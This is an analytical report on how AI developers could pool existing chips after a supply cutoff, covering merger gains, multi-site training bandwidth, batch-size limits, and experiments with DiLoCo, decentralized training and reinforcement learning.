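Suppose the largest possible training run at the time of a cutoff is 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If deliveries had continued, fivefold annual growth would have raised it to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP after one year, 10²⁹ after two and 5 × 10²⁹ after three. A pool with a gain of five also reaches 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP but allows no further growth, so its largest run is one-fifth of the size on the old trend after two years and one twenty-fifth after three.

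Pooling in stages yields the same total gain as pooling all at once. A developer might double its computing power by linking its own sites and later multiply it by 2.5 in a merger, for a fivefold total gain. Each chip can join the pool only once, so any further growth in computing has to come from better utilization or longer training runs.

For most of the first year after a cutoff, longer training runs alone could roughly make up for the missing chips. A developer that runs its largest cluster for a year instead of 100 days gets 3.65 times the FLOP without using anyone else's chips. That is more than AI 2027's merger would provide and not far short of Berg and Ho's estimate. The model arrives 265 days later, but if the developer had instead waited those 265 days while its computing power grew on the old trend, it would have started a 100-day run with only 3.2 times the computing power.

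Extending a training run from 100 days to a year multiplies its total FLOP by 3.65, but multiplying it by 3.65 again would require a run of more than three and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that developers would go beyond even one year. Pooling is most useful when developers can't extend runs any further or can't wait for a longer run to finish. The gains from pooling and longer runs also multiply, so a pool with a gain of five that runs for a year instead of 100 days would do about 18 times the original FLOP, equivalent to 1.8 years of growth.

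### Would a merged project make faster progress?

A larger run would normally give a better model, but a government that merges companies to make such a run possible also changes how they do research. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs these effects for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It expects combining Western computing power to speed up progress, but it also expects more bureaucracy and less innovation, because fewer groups would try out ideas, and sees a chance that China would respond by blockading Taiwan. It leaves open whether the speedup would outweigh these drawbacks. China might also merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently. The paper leans against centralizing for a different reason, that doing so would put too much power in one place.

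Kokotajlo is more confident that size helps. Replying to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, he argues that there are "pretty strong returns to scale in AI" and that small developers will find it very hard to compete with giant data centers and training runs. His argument implies that a company with more chips beats one with fewer, but it doesn't establish that five companies' chips are more useful under one management than under five, since the merged project might be worse run than the best of the companies it replaced.

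Only extreme mismanagement would cancel the benefit of pooling for the size of the largest training run. A project with four to five times as many chips as the leading company would have to waste at least three-quarters of them before its largest run fell below that company's. Mismanagement is more likely to slow the merged project's search for better algorithms, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress.

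If a blockade has already stopped the chips, a merger can no longer provoke one, which removes one argument against merging. But a merger increases computing power only once, while the losses from slower research accumulate every year, so merging looks worse the longer the cutoff lasts. Companies might avoid some of those losses by lending chips for a single large run and keeping their research teams separate.

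It is also unclear whether a government would choose to pool chips. Fortune's *The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic was the first real test* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks it might be better if building AGI were a government project but that this "doesn't seem super likely on current trajectory." In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, another fictional scenario, TSMC's engineers destroy their plant during a Chinese invasion, and the US president responds to the shortage by capping OpenBrain's share of chips to leave enough for everything else. If the cap were below what OpenBrain already used for training, its largest run would shrink.

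## Theory of training one model across several sites

Several sites can train one model almost as fast as a single site with the same chips, as long as exchanging gradients takes a small fraction of the time they spend computing. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates both times for a run on 3.7 million GPUs across the eastern United States, and the same simple arithmetic works for smaller pools of existing chips.

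### The time available for one update

If each site trains its own copy of the model, the sites exchange gradients once per update. The time they have for each update is:

**time per update = training time × batch size ÷ training tokens**

A bigger batch means fewer updates and more time for each, but past the critical batch size the extra text does little good. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe this trade-off with a formula that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018. It gives the number of tokens a model needs to reach a chosen loss, which is a measure of its prediction errors:

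**tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)**

At a quarter of the critical batch size, a developer needs 1.25 times the minimum number of tokens and five times the minimum number of updates. At the critical batch size, it needs twice the minimum of both. At four times the critical batch size, it needs five times the minimum number of tokens and 1.25 times the minimum number of updates.

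Under this formula, a developer gains less from pooling the closer its batch already is to the critical size. Suppose it doubles its chips and uses them to double the batch, with the same model and the same number of updates. The doubled data is worth 1.78 times as much as before if the original batch was a seventh of the critical size, but only 1.33 times as much if it was already at the critical size. The developer can avoid this loss by training a bigger model instead, which gives the chips more work per token, but then the sites have bigger gradients to exchange.

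Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) had already found almost the same growth rate with a different training setup. Epoch AI extends the rule to a run on 2,000 trillion tokens and gets a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. For Llama 3's 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives roughly 110 million, about seven times the batch Meta used. Meta could therefore have spread its run over more chips without wasting much data.

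### How long the exchange takes

Light travels through glass fiber at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes 5 microseconds per kilometer. The rest of the exchange time depends on the size of the gradient and the capacity of the link:

**exchange time = distance × 5 µs/km + parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth**

Epoch AI arranges the sites in a ring and cuts the gradient into as many pieces as there are sites. The pieces travel around the ring in both directions, and each site adds its own values to each piece as it passes. The completed sums then continue around until every site has all of them. Each link carries slightly less than one full gradient in each direction, however many sites there are.

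Chen and colleagues generally prefer to put different layers at different sites, which then send each other intermediate results instead of gradients. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) provides formulas that allow the traffic of the two methods to be compared. A link between sites carries one number per parameter if the sites exchange gradients, and one number per token for each unit of the model's width if they split the layers. The traffic is equal when the batch size in tokens equals parameters divided by width, which for Llama 3 is 405 billion ÷ 16,384, or about 25 million. Splitting the layers would send about a third less than exchanging gradients at Meta's batch size of 16 million tokens, but four times as much at 100 million. The very large batches that give distant sites enough time for each update therefore favor exchanging gradients,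 which also uses the long links far less often.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI studied whether developers could get around the shortage of sites with enough electricity for a giant campus. It picked 23 gas power plants between Illinois, Georgia and the Philadelphia area, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and imagined a new data center beside each one. The data centers would together house 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each. That is about 9.3 million H100e, a quarter of the world's estimated stock in late 2026. At 30 percent utilization, the racks would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

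The model has 72 trillion parameters but uses 4 trillion of them for each token. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion takes 1.8 million updates, which leaves about 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI allows the exchange between sites to add at most 5 percent to that time, or about a quarter of a second.

Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 kilometers of fiber. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits, so a link of 6 petabits per second (Pbps) needs 192 milliseconds to send it. The total is about 220 milliseconds, which fits within the available time. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable that carries 200 terabits per second (Tbps). The sites would need much less bandwidth if the model used all its parameters for every token, because a 4-trillion-parameter model of that kind takes the same arithmetic per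 token but has a gradient one-eighteenth the size.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, including about $290 million for burying fiber along highways and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost $90 billion and the racks $150 billion. The network estimate leaves out optical transceivers. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, each link needs 7,500 transceivers at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. Even at $1,000 apiece, they would nearly double the cost of the network. The network would still be under 1 percent of the total cost, so the omission affects supply planning more than the budget.

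The 5 percent slowdown also excludes a larger loss of efficiency from training in large batches. At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens, so the model learns about as much from its 2,000 trillion tokens as it would from 1,000 trillion in small batches. A single campus with this many chips would also lose some efficiency this way, but its faster exchanges would let it use smaller batches.

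### How large can a batch be?

The 1.1 billion figure is extrapolated from far smaller training runs. Bergsma and colleagues trained one of their larger models, with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens, one twenty-thousandth of what the 10-gigawatt run would use.

Other evidence points to smaller batches. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) estimates the largest batch that does no harm at different stages of training, using the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. Saved copies from each stage were trained for another two billion tokens with several batch sizes. The largest harmless batch grew quickly early in training, then leveled off at about 17 million tokens in both the one-billion- and seven-billion-parameter models.

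*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) fits the loss with separate penalties for a small model, small batches and too few updates. In this fit, the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of data, grows somewhat faster than the square root of the amount of data. The paper also compares this rule with earlier ones. The table extends these rules to 2,000 trillion tokens, on the assumption that the plateau in the OLMo result continues.

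| Rule | Batch size (tokens) | Time per update | Time added by a 216 ms exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo plateau, Merrill and colleagues | 17 million | 0.07 s | 300% |
| Optimal size, Bergsma and colleagues, 2,048-token sequences | 45 million | 0.2 s | 110% |
| Size needing 20% extra data, *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* | 280 million | 1.2 s | 18% |
| Optimal size, Schaipp | 300 million | 1.3 s | 16% |
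| Critical size, Bergsma and colleagues | 1.1 billion | 4.8 s | 5% |
| Optimal size, DeepSeek's rule as given by Schaipp | 2.9 billion | 12.5 s | 2% |

The true limit on batch size is probably higher than the plateau. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test might have found a higher critical batch size, and according to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million tokens. Batches of tens of millions of tokens are therefore realistic, but a billion is still a guess. At 300 million, the 23-site run would still work, but the delay would be about 16 days instead of five unless the developer bought faster links.

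In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) question the 2018 formula. Many developers now keep the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, constant for most of a run. In the paper's tests, models trained this way on small batches needed less data at first than those trained on larger batches, but more later, which is inconsistent with the formula. The best batch size kept growing as training went on. The largest model used to fit these trends had only a billion parameters, but the result is encouraging for pooling because a developer could start a run at one site and bring in others as it raised the batch size.

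Merrill and colleagues tried a similar schedule on the smaller OLMo model. They doubled the batch twice during training and reached a slightly lower loss with 43 percent fewer updates.

### Linking sites that already exist

Parts of the 10-gigawatt design would be impossible or difficult to carry out after a cutoff. The design fills every site with the same new racks, while existing sites hold several generations of chips. It also needs about 5,400 new switches, plus transceivers, which might all be hard to get. Crews would have to lay thousands of kilometers of fiber, and Epoch AI expects permits for interstate construction to be complicated.

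Parts of the design still work with older sites. Epoch AI divides each batch in proportion to each site's computing capacity, so a slower site gets less text and can finish at the same time as the others. Existing sites also have spare capacity in their network ports. According to the specifications that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, an eight-GPU H100 server can send 3.2 Tbps, so a site with 100,000 H100s could in principle send 40 Pbps, although the traffic would first have to get through the site's own network.

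A pool of two or three sites would also need far less bandwidth than 23 new ones. Take two sites that train a 2-trillion-parameter model, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. With 16-bit updates, the gradient is 32 terabits, and sending it in 0.25 seconds takes 128 Tbps in each direction. The need falls in proportion as the developer allows more time:

| Time for the exchange | Bandwidth each way | 800 Gb/s channels | Update time if the exchange adds 5% |
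|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 128 Tbps | 160 | 5 s |
| 1 s | 32 Tbps | 40 | 20 s |
| 5 s | 6.4 Tbps | 8 | 100 s |
| 60 s | 0.53 Tbps | 1 | 20 min |

Distance adds little to the required bandwidth. If the sites are 1,000 kilometers apart, the signal takes 5 milliseconds to arrive, which raises the first figure from 128 to 131 Tbps. In Epoch AI's design, one pair of fibers carries 64 channels, so three pairs would be enough even for the fastest exchange in the table. The two ends would need 320 transceivers in total.

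The row that applies depends on the run. A 100-day run on a million H100e, at 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, could train a dense 2-trillion-parameter model on 217 trillion tokens. The square-root rule gives a critical batch size of roughly 380 million tokens, at which each update would take 15 seconds. An exchange that adds 5 percent to that time takes 0.75 seconds and needs about 42 Tbps. With Meta's batch of 16 million tokens, each update would take 0.64 seconds, and an exchange over 1,000 kilometers that adds the same 5 percent would need nearly 1,200 Tbps.

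These figures assume that the chips do nothing during the exchange. In practice, they can send the last layers' gradients while still computing the earlier ones, so a slower link might be enough. A developer could also accept a longer delay. If the exchange adds 20 percent to the computing time, two equal sites still produce 1.67 times the output of one, but the gain disappears if the exchange takes as long as the computing. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit internet connection, the exchange would take 53 minutes, which is far too long unless the sites synchronize much less often.

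Bigger pools need faster links. If a developer has five times the computing power and splits the increase evenly between model size and training data, the gradient and the data each grow 2.2-fold. The critical batch size grows only 1.5-fold, so the run needs more updates, and each has to finish in two-thirds of the time. The links then need about 3.3 times the bandwidth. Training the same model for 200 days instead of 100 doubles the time per update and roughly halves the bandwidth needed.

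### Limits that apply even within one site

Even on one campus, a training run can become too large for chips to share the work efficiently. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated where this would happen for a three-month run on H100s in eight-GPU servers, after searching for the best way to split the work. Utilization began to fall substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and runs beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP were impossible.

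Utilization falls because the work is cut into pieces that are too small. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains this with the multiplication of two square matrices of width d, which takes about 2d³ operations and 3d² memory reads and writes. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the memory traffic only to a quarter, so chips with small enough pieces spend most of their time moving data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the limit at the point where utilization drops below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain, so a run beyond it is less efficient but still possible.

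The upper limit, called the latency wall, comes from steps that have to happen in order. Each layer of the model involves two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, and each takes at least about 9 microseconds, including communication. With 120 layers, an update can't take less than:

4 × 120 × 9 µs ≈ 4.3 milliseconds

Epoch AI assumes a batch of 4 million tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter. Under these assumptions, the largest model that can be trained in three months has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train. Spreading the run over Epoch's 4,800-kilometer ring adds 24 milliseconds to every update, which lowers the limit on training compute to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, even with unlimited bandwidth.

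Doubling the batch size raises all these limits about fourfold. The 2024 paper assumed that batches would grow slowly with training compute. When Epoch AI used the faster growth from *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, utilization fell at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Later measurements by Bergsma and colleagues support the faster growth, but the OLMo plateau is a reason not to rely on it.

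Better hardware can also raise the limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that utilization would hold up to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP if any number of H100s could communicate at the speed of NVLink, which then connected eight. A GB200 rack connects 72 chips, which partly meets that condition. But faster chips also need more data per second, and the H100's limit is slightly lower than the older A100's because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and network did. After a cutoff, developers would be limited to the links they had, so most further improvement would have to come from larger batches or models with fewer layers.

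A 100-day run on a million pooled H100e would stay well below these limits. The fivefold gain in the previous section's example would bring training compute to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the 2024 limit for models that use all their parameters. The US pool of 18.5 million H100e could do 4.8 × 10²⁸, more than twice that limit but below the 7 × 10²⁸ that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give for sparse models. They warn that their simplified formulas could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred, so a run this close to the limit might or might not lose efficiency.

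The developer could also run the pool for longer. In the simplified formulas, the limit rises with the square of the training time, while the computing done rises in proportion to it. A year-long run on the US pool would do about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, against a limit of roughly 3 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI also expects much of the computing at this scale to go into synthetic data and rollouts rather than pretraining, and these need no gradient exchange.

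## Experiments in training with little communication between sites

The two-site example in the previous section needs about 42 terabits per second between the sites because they exchange gradients at every update. Sites that exchange less often need far less bandwidth, but their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse. Researchers have had to measure how much worse by training models and comparing them. Most of these experiments use DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

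### Many local updates, then one shared update

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide the chips into groups that each hold a full copy of the model. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Every group starts from the same shared weights.
2. Each group trains on its own data for a set number of updates, usually 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with, and the groups average these differences.
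4. An outer optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights. It also has momentum, which means that it carries over part of the direction of earlier shared updates.

Their main test used a model with 150 million parameters. After 24,000 ordinary updates, eight groups trained it for another 64,000 with DiLoCo. The resulting model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02. Data parallelism with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication. The comparison may favor DiLoCo, because the researchers tuned only its outer optimizer. Perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher when the groups communicated every 1,000 updates instead of every 50.

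Adding groups helped less and less. With 64 groups instead of eight, the run used eight times as much data and computing, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. A developer that pooled chips this way without also training a bigger model or training for longer would gain almost nothing from the extra chips.

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but the groups still send everything at once and wait for it to arrive. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads the traffic out by splitting the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanging them at different times. The groups keep training while a fragment is in transit, then blend the shared version into their own. They also compress the differences they send to 4 bits per number. In simulations of models with 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per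 second (Gbps) were enough to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gbps. In real training runs with two groups, Streaming DiLoCo produced models of about the same quality as data parallelism did.

The fragments are important for stability. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training broke down within about 900 steps, under two sets of settings, when a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with the overlap but without the fragments.

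In the two-site example, with its 2-trillion-parameter model and 15-second updates, sharing each fragment once every 100 updates would give the sites 25 minutes to send 32 terabits, which takes about 21 Gbps. At 4 bits per number, they would need about 5 Gbps, or one eight-thousandth of the original 42 Tbps.

Each group still needs enough memory for the whole model. Training in 32-bit numbers takes 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and the optimizer's records, and DiLoCo adds another 8. A model with 2 trillion parameters therefore needs 40 terabytes, the memory of 500 H100s, before counting working data. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of the extra 8 bytes in the servers' ordinary memory, which lowers the minimum to a little over 300 H100s. A fairly small data center could hold a copy with either method.

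### What it costs to add groups

In December 2025, Epoch AI wrote that going from one group to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. It based this on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), the most careful comparison of DiLoCo with data parallelism. The researchers tuned the two methods separately at seven model sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the results to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The groups shared an update every 30 steps.

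Charles and colleagues report differences in loss, not compute, but their results allow a conversion. In their data-parallel runs, loss falls with the 0.0953 power of model size. They increase the training data in proportion to the model, so compute grows with the square of model size. A method whose loss is higher by some ratio therefore needs more compute by about:

**extra compute factor = (loss ratio)²¹**

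The table applies this to their results with eight groups.

| Parameters | Loss with 2 groups | Loss with 4 groups | Loss with 8 groups | Compute needed to make up for 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 2.2× |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 1.5× |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 1.25× |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested | not tested |

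Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 matches the eight-group penalty for the 335-million-parameter model. The penalty was larger for smaller models and fell to 1.25 at 2.4 billion parameters, the largest size tested with eight groups in this study. With two groups, DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism at 2.4 billion parameters and above. With four groups, the penalty stopped shrinking at around 0.3 percent higher loss, equivalent to about 6 percent more compute.

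For a pool of eight equal sites, a penalty of 1.25 would reduce the gain from 8 to 6.4, and a penalty of 1.5 would reduce it to 5.3. Linking two to four sites would carry almost no penalty. These figures may overstate the loss for a large pool, because Charles and colleagues compare each method at its own best batch size, while a large pool has to use big batches, which degrade DiLoCo less than data parallelism. By their fitted formulas, the best batch size for DiLoCo with eight groups at 2.4 billion parameters is about 3.5 times the best for data parallelism. As they raised the batch size further, data parallelism did worse than DiLoCo with two and four groups, and eventually worse than DiLoCo with eight.

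Using many more groups is riskier. Epoch AI extrapolates to 10,000 groups by applying the 1.5-fold loss again for every eightfold increase, which gives a total loss of 6-fold. Starting from a 1.25-fold loss, the same method gives 2.7-fold. Both figures are weakly supported because the study stopped at eight groups. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tested up to 128 groups with a 178-million-parameter model and found that every low-communication method it tried fell further behind data parallelism as groups were added. IsoLoCo, which combines the updates differently, did much better than standard DiLoCo at high group counts. A developer with hundreds of small clusters would probably do better to join nearby ones into a few larger groups first.

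### Training without waiting for every site

In the methods described so far, a shared update needs a contribution from every group, so one slow or broken site delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removed that requirement. In normal operation, each group of chips, called a learner, exchanges fragments with a central synchronizer rather than with other learners. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors and keeps the shared copy of the model.

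In the team's experiments, the model has 24 fragments, and the synchronizer updates one at every step. Each learner sends the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed since it last received that fragment. The synchronizer collects the learners' versions, calculates the shared update and sends out the new fragment. The learners keep training in the meantime and replace their old fragment when the new one arrives, normally two steps later.

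The synchronizer can go ahead once a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, has reported. The team usually set the quorum at one. But an update based on a single learner is a poor one, so the synchronizer also waits through a grace window for others to report. It can do this without delaying anyone as long as it finishes within the two steps it has available:

**spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach quorum + time to exchange the fragment)**

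If a step takes 5 seconds, the quorum takes 1 second and the exchange takes 3 seconds, 6 seconds are left. The synchronizer uses part of that time to include slower learners.

Fast learners will have processed more text than slow ones, so the synchronizer gives each learner a weight:

**weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)**

A learner that takes twice as many steps with the same batch size gets twice the weight. One that processes twice as many tokens in the same number of steps gets four times the weight, because its larger batches make each step more reliable. An offline learner gets zero weight. When it returns after a long absence, it copies the current model from another learner while the rest keep training.

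With many learners, the updates point in nearly unrelated directions, so a plain average of 16 updates is only about a quarter as long as each one. To correct this, the team averaged the updates' lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

### Simulated failures at 1.2 million chips

The team tested how the system handles breakdowns by simulating the chip failures of a huge cluster and imposing their effects on real training runs that used thousands of chips at most. It assumed that each chip fails once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the simulated cluster spent 88 percent of its time on useful work. With data parallelism, it spent 58 percent, even with software that drops the failed chips and continues with the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo*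 (Douillard 2026), Google's blog post about the work, compares 88 percent with 27 percent. The 27 percent figure is for data parallelism without that software, so 58 percent is the fairer baseline.

The assumed failure rate is also high. In Meta's Llama 3 run, unexpected interruptions occurred at a rate of about one per chip every 5.8 years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 do in the simulation. The team's results for 150,000 and 300,000 chips suggest that a data-parallel run would then spend 80 to 88 percent of its time on useful work, and a run with eight learners 96 to 98 percent. Decoupling would still increase the useful work done by a pool of a million chips, but by roughly 15 percent instead of 50.

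Model quality held up under the simulated failures. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on image tests, compared with 59.4 on image tests for data parallelism.

Data parallelism scored 69.7 on the text tests, practically even with Decoupled DiLoCo. With 9 billion parameters and no failures, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0 on text and 55.3 on images, while data parallelism scored 67.8 and 56.2. Decoupled DiLoCo seemed to do better relative to data parallelism with more training data. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with it was slightly behind one trained with data parallelism after 26 billion tokens and slightly ahead after 1.3 trillion.

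*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) tested a version of DiLoCo on a small open-source chatbot project. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team notes that this version did worse than data parallelism even in pretraining. The team's own models did about as well as the data-parallel one after light post-training, though the scores were noisy. The team's models scored lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4, without failures) and much higher on grade-school math (35.4 against 23.8).

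### Adding spare chips and mixing generations

After a cutoff, a developer might get extra chips only at certain hours, such as at night when customers use them less. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated this with a 2-billion-parameter model. Four learners trained throughout, and one to 12 more joined for stretches that covered half of the run's total computing.

| Extra chips while available | Training time, Decoupled DiLoCo | Training time, data parallelism |
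|---|---|---|
| +25% | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| +50% | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| +100% | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| +300% | 0.62 | 0.80 |

A time of 1 means no change from the run without extra chips. The Decoupled DiLoCo times match perfect scaling, so chips joining and leaving added no time. Data parallelism had to stop to copy the model to the new chips, and its run got slower unless many chips were added. Scores on text and image tests stayed about the same. In the run with 12 extra learners, the loss rose by 0.23 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo, compared with 0.07 percent for data parallelism.

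The team also trained one small model, with 2 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens, on two types of TPU, with four learners on each. One type was the v5p. The paper's text lists the other as v5e, but a table caption and the blog post list it as v6e. The slowest learners were 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added another 10 percent of artificial variation.

| Rule for shared updates | Useful time | Text score | Image score |
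|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Wait for one, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The grace window recovered nearly all the quality that the model lost when the synchronizer waited for only one learner. But the 18 percent difference in speed in this test is much smaller than the gap between an H100 and a Blackwell chip, which is about 2.5-fold. A developer could narrow the gap between learners by putting more chips in those that use the older model. The team also adjusted the number of chips per learner, but to allow for differences in memory. The test is good evidence that learners of somewhat different speeds can work together, but it does not show how well the method works when speeds differ by a factor of two or more.

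### Across the United States, and far from the frontier

Douillard reports that Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team says the eight learners ran about as fast as they would have in one data center, because each exchange fit within a single computing step.

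The team calls the comparison with data parallelism "somewhat contrived" because the run had no extra bandwidth reserved for it, which a developer would arrange for a large project. The more useful result is that distance barely slowed Decoupled DiLoCo. The team reports this run's speed but not the model's quality, so evidence on quality comes from the team's other experiments.

All of these runs are tiny compared with frontier training runs. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Charles and colleagues' largest model took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. It is encouraging that the penalty falls as models get larger, but a pooled run would use tens of thousands of times more compute than the runs that show this trend. A developer would want to test the method at a few intermediate sizes before committing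 a million chips to it for months.

Bandwidth is less of a worry at that scale. For the 5-billion-parameter model, the team calculated that eight data centers would need 0.84 Gbps with 4-bit compression to spend 95 percent of their time computing, compared with 198 Gbps for data parallelism. Compressing to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09 percent, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent, so this simple form of compression can't go much further.

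### Runs over the internet

Several small companies have trained models over the public internet, on machines with many different owners. The connections between these machines are much worse than those between large data centers. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second and calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary data parallelism at that speed would take 5,000 years.

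Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The machines made 100 local updates between exchanges and used 8-bit compression to reduce the data they sent. Each time, they computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for seven, so synchronization took up around 16 percent of the time. Epoch AI estimated that the model was about as capable as a centrally trained one from around the same time that had used a similar amount of computing.

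INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10²² FLOP. The other large internet training runs that Epoch AI listed in December 2025 were Pluralis Research's 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model and Nous Research's Consilience 40B. The largest of the three took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Pluralis splits the model's layers across machines and compresses the data they exchange up to 100-fold, so a machine can join even if its memory is far too small for the whole model, which DiLoCo doesn't allow.

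A newer run is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that Covenant AI was still training in December 2025. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team cites a 2026 paper on it by Lidin and colleagues. The run combines DiLoCo with a method that sends only the most important changes and saves the rest for later. At this model size, each trillion tokens would take about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so even ten trillion tokens would take less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

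These projects are small mainly because they have few chips. Covenant AI's network delivered about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in late 2025, equivalent to about 2,250 H100s running at the speed Meta reached with Llama 3. Epoch AI concludes that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible but that such networks are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A government or large cloud company that already controlled enough chips could use the same methods, with better links and far fewer owners to coordinate.

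### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Most of the chips in a reinforcement learning run can generate rollouts, which requires no gradient exchange. A rollout of 10,000 tokens takes up only about 40 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token. The training cluster sends much more data to these chips when it updates their weights. For a 2-trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, each update is 4 terabytes, which takes almost an hour to send over a 10 Gbps connection.

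In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the scattered chips keep working during this delay, generating answers with an older version of the model, often two to five updates behind, until the new weights arrive. They also need less memory than they would for training, because they hold the weights but not the optimizer state. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and fit on a single H100.

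Prime Intellect used this design for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described in December 2025 as the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run so far. More than 800 machines generated answers for further training of QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model. The model learns from the differences between better and worse answers, so the software discarded any group of answers that all scored the same. Each training step therefore required generating more answers, and the machines generating them used four times as much computing as the training machines.

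At that ratio, a developer with 200,000 H100e in one well-connected cluster could use another 800,000 elsewhere, so four-fifths of the pool would need only modest links. Pooling this way gives the central cluster more answers to choose from but doesn't make it any faster. Part of the fourfold ratio in INTELLECT-2 came from generating answers that the software discarded. The benefit of each additional chip would shrink once the cluster had as many useful answers as it could train on.

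Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a larger asynchronous reinforcement learning run on a centralized cluster. The run is evidence that the training method works at a larger scale, but it didn't test the method over slow links. In a project called SYNTHETIC-2, the company also generated synthetic training data on scattered machines by splitting the model's layers between them. Generating data is even easier to do over slow links than reinforcement learning, because the model's weights don't change while the machines work.

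## Experiments in mixing chip generations and makers

A pool of existing accelerators will usually contain several generations, and dividing work equally among them can make the pool slower than its newest chips alone. Suppose a developer has 100,000 old chips that each do one unit of work per second and 100,000 new ones that each do 2.5, roughly the gap between an H100 and a Blackwell chip. If every chip gets the same share of each batch, the new chips are idle 60 percent of the time. The pool does 200,000 units per second, while the new chips alone could do 250,000.

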